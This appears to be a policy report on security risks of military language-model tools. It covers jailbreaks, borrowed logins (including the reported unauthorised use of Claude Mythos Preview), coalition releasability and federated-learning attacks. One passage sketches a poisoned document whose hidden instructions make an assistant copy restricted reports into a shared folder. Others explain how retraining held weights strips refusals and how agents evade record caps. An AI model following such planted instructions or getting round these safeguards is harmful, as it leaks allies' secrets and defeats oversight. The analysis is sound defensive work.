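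A chatbot would make over-wide permissions more dangerous because it finds relevant documents wherever they are, while a person browsing a large network has to know roughly where to look. Its use is also harder to monitor, since hundreds of searches by a workstation technician are a strong warning sign but a dozen questions that retrieve the same documents are easy to miss. The log therefore has to record which documents the software retrieved for each answer as well as what the user typed.

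Narrowing *U* until it matches *K* is difficult. Traditionally, whoever held a document decided whether a colleague needed it. The Air Force Inspector General considers that approach insufficient now that so much classified material is digital. When software does the searching, nobody makes that decision. Permissions based on a person's role would have worked for Teixeira, whose job required no intelligence reports at all. They work less well for an analyst, who often can't tell in advance which report will matter. The tool could tell her that a relevant document exists and whom to ask for it, but sometimes the document's existence is secret.

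### Answers more sensitive than their sources

Another gap in access control is that a tool can combine documents a person is allowed to see into an answer they shouldn't have. Garrett Lee's hypothetical example is a question about which units will soon have readiness trouble.

US classification rules already let officials classify a compilation of unclassified facts if the facts together reveal more than each does alone. But an official has to know that the compilation exists, and a chatbot can produce a new one with each question.

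When a cleared user turns hostile, a refusal or an output filter may be all that stops him, so a jailbreak could do real damage. How much these safeguards protect depends on how hard it would be to assemble the same answer by hand. Suppose the tool refuses to rank 300 units, each with four kinds of record. The user could still look up all 1,200 records and rank the units himself. The refusal adds a few weeks' work and makes his activity more visible in the log. If he can build an agent to fetch the records one at a time, the work takes him much less time, and no single request looks suspicious. A daily cap on the records each person can retrieve would work better, provided it also covers that person's agents.

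Refusals are more useful for loyal users in this situation. A staff officer who asks for the ranking on an unclassified network may create a sensitive document without realising it. A warning would probably stop her, because she doesn't want to evade the rules. Brandon Dixon, co-founder of the security company Ent, told MeriTalk that controls need to be close enough to the work to interrupt risky actions as they happen. He described employees of a hospitality company who weren't trying to evade any rules but sent sensitive personnel records through WhatsApp. The company had approved the app, but not the AI assistant that WhatsApp had added by then.

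### Why most alarms would be false

Logging is the other part of the reply to Eoyang, and her alarms are a form of it. Crispin Burke, a retired Army helicopter pilot, notes in Small Wars Journal's *GenAI.mil* (2026) that government computers already display a banner warning users that their communications aren't private. He adds that Livelsberger's chats with a commercial service weren't private either, because police could get them with a warrant. But those chats only helped to explain the attack afterwards. To prevent harm, an alarm has to bring the right entries to someone's attention in time.

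Refusals are a poor trigger for an alarm. Honest people often reword requests that a model has refused, and a hostile person whose first jailbreak works never triggers a refusal. He would also learn from a refusal that he had asked for something forbidden, whereas a separate program could read his prompts and flag him silently. A jailbreak might get past that program too, so testers who get past a refusal should record whether the alarm went off, because the bypass matters much less if it did.

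Even an excellent alarm would mostly flag loyal people, because hostile ones are so rare. Suppose that 2 million people use a tool and 20 of them are hostile. Suppose also that the alarm catches 99% of the hostile users and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. All four figures are assumptions. The alarm then flags about 20 hostile users and about 2,000 loyal ones:

0.99 × 20 ≈ 20

0.001 × 1,999,980 ≈ 2,000

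The alarm classifies 99.9% of users correctly, but a person it flags has only about a 1% chance of being hostile. The following table shows what happens if the alarm catches fewer hostile users or flags fewer loyal ones.

| Hostile users caught | Loyal users wrongly flagged | True alarms | False alarms | Chance that a flagged person is hostile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.1% | 20 | 2,000 | 1% |
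| 50% | 0.1% | 10 | 2,000 | 0.5% |
| 99% | 0.01% | 20 | 200 | 9% |
| 50% | 0.01% | 10 | 200 | 5% |

An alarm that misses half the hostile users but raises a tenth as many false alarms produces a much better list, though it leaves ten hostile people unnoticed. The true number of hostile users is unknown. Convictions give only a minimum, and there are still new ones. *Army sergeant pleads guilty in plot to sell military secrets to China* (Seck, 2026) reports that Sgt. Jian Zhao pleaded guilty in November 2026 to taking part in a conspiracy to transfer national defense information.

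If each review takes an hour, one full-time employee would need only about a year to get through 2,000 alarms. But if the alarm has an independent 0.1% chance of wrongly flagging each loyal user every month, it will flag about 24,000 of them at least once over a year.

Reviewers could shorten the list with a second check, on whether the documents behind a person's answers fit his job. If this check kept 90% of the hostile users on the list but only 5% of the loyal ones, 18 hostile people and 100 loyal ones would remain, so about one in seven would be hostile. Teixeira would have stayed on the list, since a technician has no reason to read war reports. Livelsberger, who asked about explosives and took no documents, might have dropped off. Reviewers would also need to confirm that the account's owner was the one typing, since someone else may have borrowed the login.

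Eoyang asks when a system should alert a user's chain of command. Teixeira's supervisors already knew about him and kept most of what they knew from security officials, so an alert sent only to them might have achieved nothing. Alerts should also go to the security office.

Her hardest example is a service member on nuclear watch who comes to believe, through conversations with chatbots, that the world is a simulation. An alarm for signs of mental illness might drive away the people it is meant to help. Burke cites a survey in which people who turned to chatbots for mental health support gave anonymity as one reason. If troops learn that the work tool reports them, they can have the same conversation with a public chatbot on their own phones, where the Department can't see it.

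A 1% chance that someone is hostile justifies discreetly checking their log, but hardly justifies suspending their account or calling their commander. Teixeira's colleagues said little partly because they feared that security officials might "overreact". If every alarm led to a suspension, about 99 in 100 suspensions would fall on loyal people, and colleagues would have more reason to keep quiet.

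## A contractor's login: the unauthorised use of Claude Mythos Preview

The case for trusting cleared users assumes that the person typing is the account's owner. In April 2026 a small online group reportedly used Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that Anthropic had restricted to selected organisations, for at least two weeks, partly through a contractor's login. The model was a commercial product rather than a defense tool, and there are no reports that the incident occurred on a military network.

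### Two weeks in a vendor's system

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7 but withheld it from general release because it was good at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026), Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model for attacks overnight and found working ones in the morning. Anthropic gave access to a dozen launch partners, including Apple and Microsoft, and about 40 other organisations so they could repair their systems before attackers had a similar tool.

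Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), published on April 21, reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access to the model on the day it was announced and had used it regularly since. The forum was a Discord channel for people who collect information about unreleased models. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) reported that one member worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. The group combined that person's credentials with details from a data breach at Mercor, a startup that recruits people to train AI, and worked out where the model was.

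Reports differ on how much the login mattered, and The Next Web puts more weight on the guess about the model's location. Most likely, the contractor's login was valid but gave access to a model that nobody had meant it to reach.

The group reportedly said it acted out of curiosity. According to Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*, it gave the model simple tasks such as building websites and avoided anything related to cyberattacks so that Anthropic would not notice. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reported on April 23 that the group still had access. Anthropic does not appear to have said publicly when the access ended.

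### What Anthropic confirmed

Anthropic confirmed less than many headlines implied, saying that it was investigating "a report claiming unauthorized access" through a vendor's environment. CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model* adds that the company had so far found no breach beyond that environment and no compromise of its own systems. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to its advanced Mythos AI model* quotes the same statement but opens by saying that Anthropic was investigating unauthorised access, as if the company had confirmed it.

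The reported date, route and motive, and the claim that the prompts were harmless, all rest on Bloomberg's unnamed source and the documents its reporters saw. The source also demonstrated the model live, which is good evidence that the group had access in April but not of what it had done in the previous two weeks. The source feared reprisal, and so had a reason to describe the use as innocent. If the group did choose dull tasks to stay unnoticed, records of its use would look the same whether its members were hobbyists or spies waiting for a better moment. The claim that the group could also use other unreleased Anthropic models comes from the same source alone.

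Anthropic does not appear to have published the result of its investigation. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four other incidents, in which Claude models broke into outside systems during tests. For that assessment, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts, mostly looking for signs of internet access in its own tests and training. Such a search wouldn't identify a stranger who had used a vendor's account to make a website.

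Critics focused on the two weeks. In IANS's *Unauthorized Users Have Already Gained Access to Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026), the security expert Jake Williams argued that a company with a truly dangerous model would have excellent software for detecting unusual use. He concluded that Anthropic was restricting Mythos more because it lacked computing capacity than for security. That doesn't follow, because a company can believe its model is dangerous and still monitor a vendor's system poorly. His complaint about detection is fair if the reported dates are right.

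### How far the case carries over

GenAI.mil, which has well over a million users, including contractors, is harder to enter this way. Someone can post a password on a forum in seconds, but a stranger would need a user's chip-based common access card, its PIN, and a way onto the Department's network. A cardholder can still lend out the card and PIN, walk away from an open session, or type questions for somebody else.

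Cleared people have lent credentials before. In a February 2014 memo to Congress, published by NBC News, the National Security Agency said that a civilian employee had let Edward Snowden use his digital certificate to open classified material that the agency had denied to Snowden. According to the memo, the employee also typed his password at Snowden's terminal, where Snowden captured it, but did not know that Snowden meant to leak anything. Snowden had publicly denied stealing passwords a few weeks earlier. If the agency's account is right, the network's records would have shown a trusted employee reading documents he was entitled to read.

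The card also protects only the systems that require it. In December 2018 the Defense Department's Inspector General reported that some facilities holding technical data on missile defense did not consistently require users to log in with a second proof of identity besides a password. The audit did not find a theft, and the facilities may have fixed the weakness since.

The closest parallel to the Mythos case would probably be a breach at a supplier. A company that builds a military version of its model has to develop and test it, and may hire contractors to help, as Anthropic does. GenAI.mil requires the Department's card, but a test copy of the same model could sit in a supplier's system behind an ordinary login. An intruder there would get the model but not the Department's documents, so the damage would depend on what the model can do and how readily it does what the intruder asks.

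David Lindner, a security chief whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, said a leak of Mythos was "bound to happen" because thousands of people probably had access across the chosen companies. He is right in general terms, since more users make a leak more likely. Suppose one login in 100,000 falls into a stranger's hands each year. This rate is invented, because one incident isn't enough to estimate the real one. A tool with 5,000 users would then have about a 5% chance of at least one such case in a year, and a tool with 1.7 million users would average 17 cases. Lindner also said that China must already have the model, but he offered no evidence beyond the hobbyists' success, which depended on a member who already had a login.

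### When someone else is typing

A borrowed login changes all four conditions for harm. Because of vetting, few card holders have a motive to misuse the tool, but a stranger who has gone to the trouble of getting a card wants something, even if it is only a look at a new model. A refusal is more likely to stop him, because he has no colleague or manual to turn to. He also gains more from an answer than a weapons engineer would.

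The largest change is in detection, because the log records a stranger's failed jailbreaks under the account owner's name. The risk of losing a career or going to prison, which restrains a cleared user, therefore falls on the owner. The stranger can keep rewording his prompts, much like a member of the public, until someone notices or cancels the access card. Investigators will start with the owner, who may truthfully deny typing the prompts.

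The earlier formula can take this into account. Let *s* be the share of logins that strangers are using, and let *m*′, *b*′, *g*′ and *e*′ be the strangers' values for motive, barrier, gain and escape from detection. Then

*H* = *N* × [(1 − *s*) × *m* × *b* × *g* × *e* + *s* × *m*′ × *b*′ × *g*′ × *e*′]

With the invented shares used earlier, 1.7 million vetted users gave an *H* of 1.7. Suppose that strangers hold one login in 100,000, or 17 logins. Suppose also that half of them want something the model refuses, that the refusal is the only thing stopping half of those, that the output would help half of that group, and that logging misses four in five of the people helped. The strangers then add another 1.7 to *H*. On these numbers, 17 stolen logins carry as much risk from jailbreaks as all the legitimate users.

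Most borrowed logins probably don't belong in *s*. A clerk who is locked out of her account and uses a colleague's to finish a travel form breaks the rules, but the Department has vetted her too. Her session still makes the log somewhat less useful, because reviewers who keep finding harmless explanations for odd sessions will start to expect them.

Monitoring could still catch a stranger who works at odd hours, appears in two places at once or asks about matters outside the account owner's job. Monitoring is weaker against someone who behaves as the Discord group reportedly did. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that in September Anthropic introduced a system for business customers that automatically watches for misuse without retaining their data. Software that looks for harmful requests won't flag a stranger who makes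 harmless ones. Anthropic couldn't see the prompts sent to Claude Gov, so only the Department could have noticed a stranger there.

### Versions that refuse less

Low-refusal models of the kind the Department sought and EdgeRunner built make sense if the users are trustworthy. When a login is shared, the model still rarely refuses requests, but there is no longer any assurance that the person using it is trustworthy.

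Anthropic's later models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model, but Fable 5, which the company released to the public in June, has classifiers on top, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic's Mythos AI reportedly cracked NSA classified systems in hours*. The classifiers send dangerous-looking requests to a less capable model. Someone with a stolen login for the restricted Mythos 5 doesn't have to get round them.

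Classifiers aren't a complete barrier. Amazon's researchers found a way around Fable's classifiers within days and told the government. Anthropic called the method narrow, and Alex Stamos, Facebook's former head of security, reviewed the research and agreed.

If *j* is the chance that a person counted in *H* finds a working jailbreak before giving up or getting caught, a standard model exposes the Department to *H* × *j* harmful users, and a version without refusals exposes it to all of *H*. If *H* is 3.4, as in the example with stolen logins, and *j* is one in five, that is about 0.7 harmful users for the standard model and 3.4 for the other. If *j* is close to one, because a working jailbreak is widely shared on forums, the two versions are almost equally dangerous when a stranger gets access. Nobody can know how much protection is lost by removing refusals without first testing how hard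 they are to bypass.

Keeping the group of users small reduces the risk more directly. If a low-refusal version goes to 2,000 bomb technicians, a rate of one stolen login per 100,000 users a year means one theft every 50 years on average. But such groups tend to grow. Anthropic's programme had reached roughly 200 organisations in 15 countries by late May, according to IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims*, and every addition brings more logins and more contractors.

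If a model runs on a team's own laptop, anyone who has the laptop and can unlock it can use the model, and no administrator can stop him by cancelling an account. If the laptop is stolen, any log stored on it is lost too. The Special Forces teams that most need such a model are therefore also the users whose identity the Department is least able to check. The Department would have to rely mainly on disk encryption and strict control of the laptop.

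Developers can also limit which refusals they remove. A version for bomb technicians has to answer questions about explosives, but it can still refuse to help with breaking into computers, which its users don't need. An unauthorised user would then get a tool that is dangerous on one subject instead of every subject.

### Whether stronger identity checks are the answer

A security officer could accept all this and still reply that the fault lies in the login, and that the remedy is to make credentials harder to steal and harder to use when borrowed. On this view, the model's refusals are irrelevant.

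An identity check stops a stranger's whole session, including the routine requests for documents that no model would refuse. It also spares honest users the mistaken refusals that stricter models produce. The Discord group reportedly asked for nothing that a model would decline, so stronger refusals would not have hindered it.

The Department is also better placed than a commercial supplier to check identities, because it already holds the nationality, employer and background check of everyone with a card. On June 12 the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to restrict Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to US citizens. The company could not verify its customers' nationality at scale, so with 90 minutes' notice it shut both models down worldwide, according to TechSpot. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some early testers, including Cisco,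 kept their access to the preview.

The reply explains the Mythos incident less well. The contractor apparently was the login's real owner, so a fingerprint reader would have let the same person in. A rule limiting which models that login could open would have helped more. Identity checks also fail when the owner cooperates, since he can log in properly and read the answers to a friend. Hostile software on a user's computer can also send prompts through a session she opened with her own card.

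Better checks therefore reduce *s*, but not to zero. Suppose they cut the number of stolen logins to a tenth. The strangers' part of *H* falls from 1.7 to 0.17, and with *j* at one in five, the number of harmful users falls from about 0.68 to 0.37. Making jailbreaks half as likely to succeed, with no change in stolen logins, reduces the number of harmful users to 0.34. On these invented figures, the two remedies have about the same effect on harm that requires a jailbreak, mainly because better refusals also hinder hostile insiders using their own cards.

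The identity check should still get funding first on a tool that searches documents, because a stranger could get most of what they would want from it without a jailbreak. But if a model is dangerous because of its own abilities, such as writing working attacks, relying on a strong login instead of refusals would let anyone with a borrowed access card use those abilities.

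## Models shared with coalition partners

The Defense Department can check a cardholder against its own records because it vetted that person. An allied officer's own government vets her, and it looks for loyalty to that country. She can be honest, cleared and good at her job, and still want information that the United States or a third ally has decided not to give her. Her superiors may expect her to look for it. So the argument that vetted users rarely have a motive to get past a safeguard is weaker for tools that several nations share.

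### NATO's Maven Smart System

The best-documented shared tool is NATO's version of the Maven Smart System, a platform from the American company Palantir that combines military data from many sources and includes language models. NATO's communications agency, NCIA, completed the purchase on March 25, 2025, for Allied Command Operations, which runs the alliance's military operations (NCIA, *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system*, 2025). The system reached full capability on June 22, 2026, and is now allowed to run on NATO's classified network, according to Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026). *Coalition Operations*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says initial security approval took six months and full approval a year, while approval on US networks can take 18 months.

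NATO's Maven system has more than 10,000 users, according to SIGNAL Media's *NATO’s ‘Digital Lethality Branch’ Breaks Records in Drive for Alliance-Wide Interoperability*. They work in NATO's headquarters, whose staff come from the member states. Some of those states, including Germany and France, have not adopted Maven for their own forces.

*Artificial Intelligence and Military Operations Research* (Gustave, 2026), a slide deck by an American officer at the alliance's military headquarters, lists two deployed language models, Mistral Small from the French firm Mistral and Llama from Meta. One use is to extract people, places and their connections from raw intelligence reports and build a picture of the enemy's forces. Another is to let staff query data from all 32 nations about which forces are available for a plan. This second use is close to the readiness ranking in Garrett Lee's hypothetical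 example, except that the units belong to 32 governments.

A nation that gives NATO intelligence can attach a caveat limiting who may see the material or what they may use it for. Lt. Col. Ash Lubecke, chief of AI for the NATO team that runs Maven, told SIGNAL Media that the NATO staff responsible for the data decide how to turn caveats into rules in the system. In his example, a nation marks a commercial image as not for targeting, and a tag in the image's metadata keeps it out of the targeting tools so nobody can use it there by mistake. He contrasted this with a database that relies on its outer wall, where "once you’re past that wall, you have access to everything".

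Gustave's slides list access controls based on a person's identity and on the classification and other attributes of the data, with permissions for each user and each item. *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO* (Rozouvan, 2026) reports that the programme's director, Col. Arnel David, has said the system complies with two NATO standards, STANAG 4774 and 4778. STANAG 4774 sets out how to write a confidentiality label, and STANAG 4778 how to bind that label to its data.

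Almost all of this information comes from the officers who run the programme. They have not said whether the software checks a user's permissions before it passes a report to Llama, whether the models remember earlier conversations, or whether anyone has tuned them on NATO documents. They also give no breakdown of users by nation and no results from tests against jailbreaks or poisoned documents. Neither their interviews nor NATO's announcements mention any misuse by a partner, but this is weak evidence that none has occurred, since allies would probably settle such an incident quietly.

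In November 2026, OpenAI announced that it was giving NATO's core institutions access to its advanced cybersecurity models, according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI gives NATO access to advanced cyber defense models*, which also reports that NATO has used up to 300 billion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) in a month. *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI* (Tucker, 2026) reports that NATO operators built and deployed AI agents with OpenAI's help in a November exercise. Like Mythos, these models are risky mainly because of what they can do, so refusals matter more for them than for a tool that searches documents.

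### American networks for allies

The Pentagon exchanges classified information with allies over networks it calls mission partner environments. The DoD inspector general's *Evaluation of a Line of Effort in the DoD’s Implementation* (2025) found that the Department still uses many separate networks for this, each set up with a particular partner. The Air Force is developing a single replacement called SABRE. Its listed functions are chat, email, file sharing, and voice and video calls, none of which requires a language model. The commands for the Middle East and the Indo-Pacific are building their own systems to connect the existing networks.

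Separate networks are clumsy, but they limit what a jailbroken chatbot can reveal. If a network holds only what the United States and Japan have agreed to share, a Japanese officer who jailbreaks its chatbot can't extract American or Australian secrets withheld from Japan. The Department wants to put the material on one network and use labels on each item to control who sees it. In a July 2025 report, DoD OIG found that the Department had no standard for those labels. The chief information officer's office had agreed to write one, but the recommendation was still open when the report appeared. A month later, Defense One's *DOD’s IT agency zooms in on secret cloud for strategic partners* (2025) described the Department's plans for a classified cloud shared with Indo-Pacific partners and attributed slow progress partly to outdated policies.

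Language models may also help decide what allies can see. CSET reports that coalitions track national caveats in "enormous spreadsheets" and suggests that systems such as Maven could speed up foreign disclosure, the process by which officials approve releasing information to another country. If an official accepts a model's mistaken suggestion to release a document, the document gets the wrong label, and later safeguards that rely on that label will let it through.

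### Why releasability is hard to carry into a model's answer

A document's releasability marking shows which nations may see it. An American report marked "REL TO USA, GBR" may be shared with British personnel who have the right clearance and need-to-know, while one marked NOFORN may not be shared with any foreigner. This works well for documents because the marking stays on the document, but a language model writes new text, which is unmarked unless the surrounding software marks it.

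The cautious rule is that a summary may go only to nations that could see every one of its sources. If one source is releasable to A, B and C, another to A and B, and a third to A and C, the summary is releasable to A alone. This quickly becomes restrictive. If each source has a probability *p* of being releasable to B, and the markings are independent, the chance that a summary of *k* sources is releasable to B is

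*P* = *p*^*k*

With *p* at 90%, a summary of ten reports has a 35% chance of reaching B, and a summary of 20 has a 12% chance. Reports on one subject tend to have similar markings, so more summaries would reach B than these figures suggest. But staff who find that nearly every summary is for A only will want to relax the rule, for instance by counting only the sources the model used. Nobody can reliably tell which those were, since all of the reports were in its input.

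Binding a label to a file doesn't solve this. Suppose an analyst asks a model to describe Lubecke's commercial image and pastes the description into a report. The label still protects the image, but the description can reach the targeting tools unless the software copies the label to it. The same thing can happen when a model extracts a unit's name from a restricted report and adds it to a shared picture of the enemy's forces. Software can pass labels on at each step, but every application that staff build on the platform has to do so.

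If an assistant stores notes from its conversations and uses them to answer other people, it can reveal a fact from a restricted report weeks later with no sign of where the fact came from. The notes therefore need labels too, and the software has to check those labels for each new user.

Tuning, in which a developer continues a model's training on new documents, is the hardest case. Facts from the documents are spread through the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, and no one can label or remove them individually. Models can also memorise passages and repeat them. Under a cautious rule, an organisation would share the tuned model only with nations allowed to see every document used to tune it. It could instead tune one model for each group of nations, but it would then have as many models as the Pentagon now has partner networks.

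### An officer of nation B asks about a harbour

Suppose nations A and B share an assistant that holds 1,000 reports, of which both may see 600 and only A may see the other 400. An officer from B asks whether her ships can use a certain harbour next week. Five reports are relevant. Three, which both nations may see, describe the harbour as deep, quiet and open. The other two, for A only, come from an informant in the harbour office who says that the army will close the harbour on Thursday.

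If the system filters reports before retrieval, the software takes the user's nationality from her login and searches only the 600 reports she may see. The model receives the three releasable reports and tells her that the harbour is suitable. She could jailbreak the model and make it say almost anything, including an invented warning, but it could not repeat the informant's warning because it never received it.

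The drawback is that she gets an answer with an important error. The error results from A's decision to withhold the reports, and she would have been no better off with paper files. The software could help by alerting A's disclosure officer when an ally asks a question on which A has restricted reports. A person could then decide whether to warn her.

In the second design, the search returns all five reports, and the model has standing instructions not to reveal A's reports to B. The model will usually comply. But if the officer asks which day would be best, it may well advise against Thursday, since it has read that the harbour will be closed. She has then learned the essential fact from an honest question. If she becomes suspicious and finds a wording that gets past the instructions, the model may quote the reports, and A may lose its informant. A jailbreak matters only in this design,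 where only the model's refusal keeps B's officer from seeing A's reports.

The second design can produce answers that steer ships away from danger without saying why, which the first design can't do. Such answers are useful to both allies. But unlike A's disclosure officer, a model can't reliably judge how much its advice reveals.

The four conditions for harm show how much this choice matters. In the earlier invented example, *H*, the maximum number of users who could do harm with a jailbreak, was 1.7 on a platform with 1.7 million users. Suppose that 200 officers of B use the shared assistant and that one in 20 of them, or ten people, would like to see A's reports. Under the second design, only the refusal stops them, and everything in those reports would be new to them. If logging misses one in five of them, *H* is 2. On these numbers, jailbreaks pose slightly more risk among 200 allied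 officers than among all the users of GenAI.mil. Under the first design, the refusal stops nobody, so the barrier term and *H* are both zero.

Logging may also work less well than in a single force. If B's government keeps the logs, it has little reason to punish its own officer for learning too much about A. If A keeps the logs, it can complain and close her account, but it can't take away her clearance or prosecute her as easily as it could one of its own officers.

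Filtering before retrieval still depends on accurate labels. If officials mislabel four of the 400 restricted reports as releasable to both nations, B's officers can read them by asking ordinary questions, and neither the filter nor a refusal will prevent it. A tester can look for such errors without a jailbreak by logging in as an officer of B and asking about facts that appear only in A's reports.

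The filter also does not stop a poisoned input. Someone in B's government, or an intruder on B's network, could contribute a document with hidden instructions to copy related material into a shared folder. When an officer of A asks a question, the search correctly returns that document along with A's restricted reports, because she is allowed to see both. If the assistant can save files and follows the instructions, it copies A's reports to a folder that B can read. Software could block the copy by giving every answer the marking of its most restricted source and refusing to save text marked for A only in a shared folder.

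### Access to a tool and possession of its weights

When a partner uses a hosted tool, its prompts go to a model on the host's servers. The host can log the prompts, filter the answers, fix newly discovered jailbreaks and close accounts. OpenAI probably provides NATO with a hosted tool, since the company reports how many tokens NATO has used. Jailbreak testing of a hosted tool is informative because users will get the same model and filters as the testers did.

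A partner who holds the weights can run the model on its own computers, outside the supplier's filters and logs, and can train it to stop refusing. EdgeRunner did this to its own 20B model with little loss in the model's other military skills. A partner with ordinary technical staff could probably do the same. If a red team found no jailbreak after a month of testing, that result would hold only until the partner retrained the model. In the earlier formula, *j*, the chance that a person counted in *H* gets past the refusals, is close to one.

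NATO hosts its Maven system in its own data centres and controls every software update, so it holds the models' weights, while an officer at one of its headquarters only has access to the tool and can't alter Llama. Refusal testing is therefore informative about those users, but not about what a member government could do at home. However, Mistral and Meta publish the weights of these models, so NATO's copies give a government nothing it couldn't already download. A version tuned on NATO's secrets would be different, because a government with a copy could query it as often as it liked without leaving a record.

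Allies value this control for political reasons. TVN24's *Obawy o system NATO. Producent zapewnia*, which relays a Reuters interview from October 2026, quotes the Palantir executive Louis Mosley as saying that the system has no kill switch and that neither Palantir nor the US government can shut it down remotely. He also said that customers decide whether Palantir's staff help run it. European governments had grown more worried about depending on American suppliers after restrictions on a military satellite service disrupted Ukrainian drones. In April, the head of Germany's cyber command ruled out buying Maven, calling it unthinkable that a private company's employees would have access to a national military database.

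The same independence makes NATO responsible for the safeguards. OpenAI says it can update its filters on the Defense Department's classified networks. But if a jailbreak for Llama spreads online, Meta can't update NATO's copy, so NATO's own staff have to notice the problem and install a fix.

### Models that allies train together

Allies could also train a model jointly without exchanging documents, through a method called federated learning. Each nation starts with the same model, trains it on its own private text and sends back only the changed weights. A coordinator combines the results, returns the new model to everyone, and repeats the process until the model stops improving. The usual way of combining them is a weighted average:

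*w* = (*n*₁*w*₁ + *n*₂*w*₂ + … + *n*ₖ*w*ₖ) / (*n*₁ + *n*₂ + … + *n*ₖ)

Here *w*₁ is the set of weights from the first nation and *n*₁ is the amount of text it trained on. The other nations see the weights but not the text, so they have to trust what the first nation reports for both.

*Exploring Potential Prompt Injection Attacks in Federated Military LLMs and Their Mitigation* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2025) describes four ways that sharing a model among allies could go wrong. The first is leakage of secrets. A participant questions the shared model repeatedly, has experts check the answers, and gradually assembles classified facts such as missile locations. The second is free-riding, where a nation uses the shared model but holds back its own data. The third is disruption, where an attacker introduces subtle errors into how the model reasons about missions or equipment. In the fourth,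 an attacker feeds false information into the training, and it spreads to every ally's copy, where it could hide warnings or distort the picture of an adversary.

The researchers, from two South Korean universities and a defence research institute, call all four prompt injection, but the term fits loosely. They define the term as interference with a model after deployment, as opposed to tampering with its training data, yet much of what they describe under disruption and misinformation is tampering with training data or weights. Leakage involves a user asking for secrets directly, which is closer to a jailbreak, and a free-rider doesn't need to attack the model at all.

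They propose a technical and a policy remedy. For the first, some language models would play the attacker and others the defender while military experts review the results. Other models would then monitor the deployed system, fix minor faults automatically and pass serious ones to people. For the second, experts would set the basic security requirements, language models would draft rules and look for gaps in them, and a committee would approve the result after expert review.

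The paper, which first appeared in January 2025, is labeled a perspective. It reports no experiments, so it doesn't show how often the attacks would succeed or whether the remedies would stop them. It says militaries are increasingly adopting federated learning for language models, but its main example is the US Defense Department exploring the method with allies and others, and it doesn't describe a model that allies have trained this way. Its list of threats is still useful, especially the first one.

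The proposed wargames could measure how much secret text a joint model repeats, which would be worth knowing before anyone shares the model. They would be much less useful for teaching the model to refuse requests for that text, because every participant holds the weights and could remove the refusals. Protection has to come earlier, during training, and Lee and colleagues mention one suitable technique, differential privacy, as future work. It adds random noise during training so that no single document has much influence on the model, though this usually makes the model somewhat less accurate.

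Federated learning keeps each nation's documents at home, but the trained model may still reveal facts from them. A nation that contributes training on its secrets in effect gives every participant whatever the model memorised. The allies could avoid this by training only on text that all of them may see, but then they could simply pool the documents, and the main remaining advantage of federated learning would be saving bandwidth, which the paper also mentions.

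## What the Pentagon's red-team exercise tested, and what to test first

The Defense Department has published little about how it divides testers' time between jailbreaks and other problems, such as poisoned documents, wrong labels, borrowed logins and mistaken refusals. The exercise it has described most fully was in military medicine, and it seems to have dealt mainly with the mistakes models make when honest people use them.

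### The exercise in military medicine

In the fall of 2024, the Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) tested three popular language models with the help of Humane Intelligence, a technology nonprofit. More than 200 people, including clinicians and health care analysts, tried the models for summarising clinical notes and as a medical advice chatbot. They reported more than 800 possible vulnerabilities and biases, according to the Military Health System's *2024 Lays the Foundation for Using Artificial Intelligence in Military Medicine* (2025).

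DefenseScoop's *CDAO exposes ‘biases that could impact the military’s healthcare system’* (2025) reports that the participants were volunteers from the military health system. The organisers told them to simulate real work, such as summarising a patient's record or seeking clinical advice, and to use fictional patients. CDAO masked the names of the models and would not disclose them afterwards.

The participants were therefore acting as honest users. A doctor is well placed to notice when a summary omits an allergy or when the advice gets worse for female patients. Nothing in the published account suggests that the organisers asked anyone to extract forbidden answers, although some participants may have tried.

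The Department does not appear to have published how it categorized the findings or how many involved refusals, either mistaken ones or ones a participant got past. Its spokesperson named only one type of finding, demographic bias. *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models* (November 2025), in which researchers asked Microsoft's Copilot to suggest military uses for language models, still described the study as unpublished.

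The 800 findings are hard to interpret without those details. They average about four per participant, but several people may have reported the same weakness. The Department also hasn't said how many prompts the participants wrote, and 800 failures would be much more alarming in 2,000 prompts than in 100,000.

*Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior* describes a civilian exercise in which clinicians and engineers tested models with realistic prompts. The organisers deliberately left out jailbreaks, asking participants not to add adversarial commands that nobody would use in real care. That makes sense in a hospital, where a doctor is more likely to cause harm by trusting a wrong summary than by jailbreaking the software. Much of the office work on GenAI.mil is similar in this respect.

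CDAO also planned to turn the results into benchmark datasets for judging future vendors, and its spokesperson said it was writing a playbook so that other parts of the Department could run similar exercises. Both could be more useful than the count. Defense One's *800-plus 'potential vulnerabilities and biases' may afflict AI-infused medical services* quotes Matthew Johnson, who led the pilot for CDAO, describing it as a way of generating "a mass of testing data". OrangeSlices AI's *CDAO Sponsors Crowdsourced AI Assurance Pilot in the Context of Military Medicine* mentions that an earlier CDAO exercise, in spring 2024, offered participants a financial bounty. A bounty probably attracts people who are good at breaking software, but a red team for an internal tool also needs people who can recognise bad medical advice, such as invited clinicians.

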